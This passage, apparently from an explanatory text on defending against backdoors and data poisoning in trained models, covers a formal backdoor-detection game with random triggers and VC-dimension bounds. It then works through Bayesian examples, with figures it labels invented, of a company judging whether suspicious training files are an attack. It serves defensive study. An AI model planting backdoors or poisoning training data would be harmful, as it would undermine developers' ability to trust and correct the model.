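A defender can do better than in the zero-distance case if the attacker's freedom is limited. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze this as a game about altered models in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function f, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and must then produce an altered function that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

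The trigger must be chosen at random. Suppose every available function returns 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. Changing one such function into another only moves the 1 to a different input. An attacker who picks both functions can therefore make the original look just like the altered version, and the defender can't do better than guess.

With a random trigger, a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability of about

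1 − constant × VC × ε

or at least one half. Here VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. The defender predicts the answer for the suspicious input from a small random sample of the function's other answers, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most samples miss it, so a prediction that differs from the function's actual answer is a sign of a backdoor.

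The company can't rely on this, because its attacker chose the version number to resemble one a compiler vendor would choose. The game also doesn't include drift. But many practical limits on attackers similarly prevent them from matching everything the defender can see. For example, an attacker who controls one sensor can't match the readings of the others, and an attacker without a developer's key can't produce a valid signature.

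Knowing how drift behaves can also help a company tell the two cases apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of compiler updates appear in more files the following month, while only 30% of attackers upload more files. The distance is then at least 0.6. A company that raises an alarm when the number of files fails to grow will wrongly flag 10% of compiler updates and miss 30% of attacks. But it has to wait a month, and the figure for attackers will probably change once they learn about the rule. The company could also buy the new compiler and see which version number it writes. If no such compiler exists, the innocent explanation becomes much less likely. If it does exist, an attacker may have copied its version number, so this check can't show that the files are harmless.

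Outside records can help even when the files are identical, because the total variation distance then applies to the files and records together. In the earlier invented figures for the upload log, half of all attackers but only 1% of compiler updates use three accounts or fewer, so the distance rises from 0 to at least 0.49. A rule that flags new files from three accounts or fewer would falsely flag 1% of compiler updates and miss half of the attacks.

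### From an alarm to a probability

Even a good test can leave an attack unlikely if attacks are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 drift alarms comes from an attack, and that the company has a second test that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of innocent changes. Out of 10,000 alarms, 100 are attacks, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 innocent changes. The chance that a flagged change is an attack is

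90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

If the company then finds a source record that is 50 times as likely under an attack as under an innocent change, the odds of an attack rise from 90:990 to 4,500:990, and the probability rises to 82%. This assumes that the record and the test provide independent evidence. If the test tends to flag innocent files that come from a single account, for example, multiplying by 50 counts some of the same evidence twice.

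| Evidence | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Drift alarm only | 1% |
| Alarm and test | 8% |
| Alarm and source record | 34% |
| Alarm, test and source record | 82% |

No test on the 500 files can have these error rates. It would need a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between the two histories, and the actual distance is zero. A positive result would leave the chance of an attack at 1%. That chance could rise to 34%, but only with evidence from the source record.

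When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. If the test caught every attack but had a 10% false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. If it caught 90% of attacks but had a 1% false alarm rate, that share would be 48%. Pichler and colleagues say that almost all papers on backdoor detection test their methods only on backdoored models and don't report how often they flag clean ones. Without that rate, a company can't do this calculation.

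The share of alarms that come from attacks is probably the hardest figure to estimate, since nobody counts unnoticed attacks. If that share were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the probability of an attack would be 31% instead of 82% with the same test and source record.

But the company may not need a high probability of an attack before it acts. If training on polluted files costs 20 times as much as discarding innocent ones, it should discard the files whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. At 8%, discarding is cheaper, even though the company would throw away more than 11 innocent changes for every attack it stopped.
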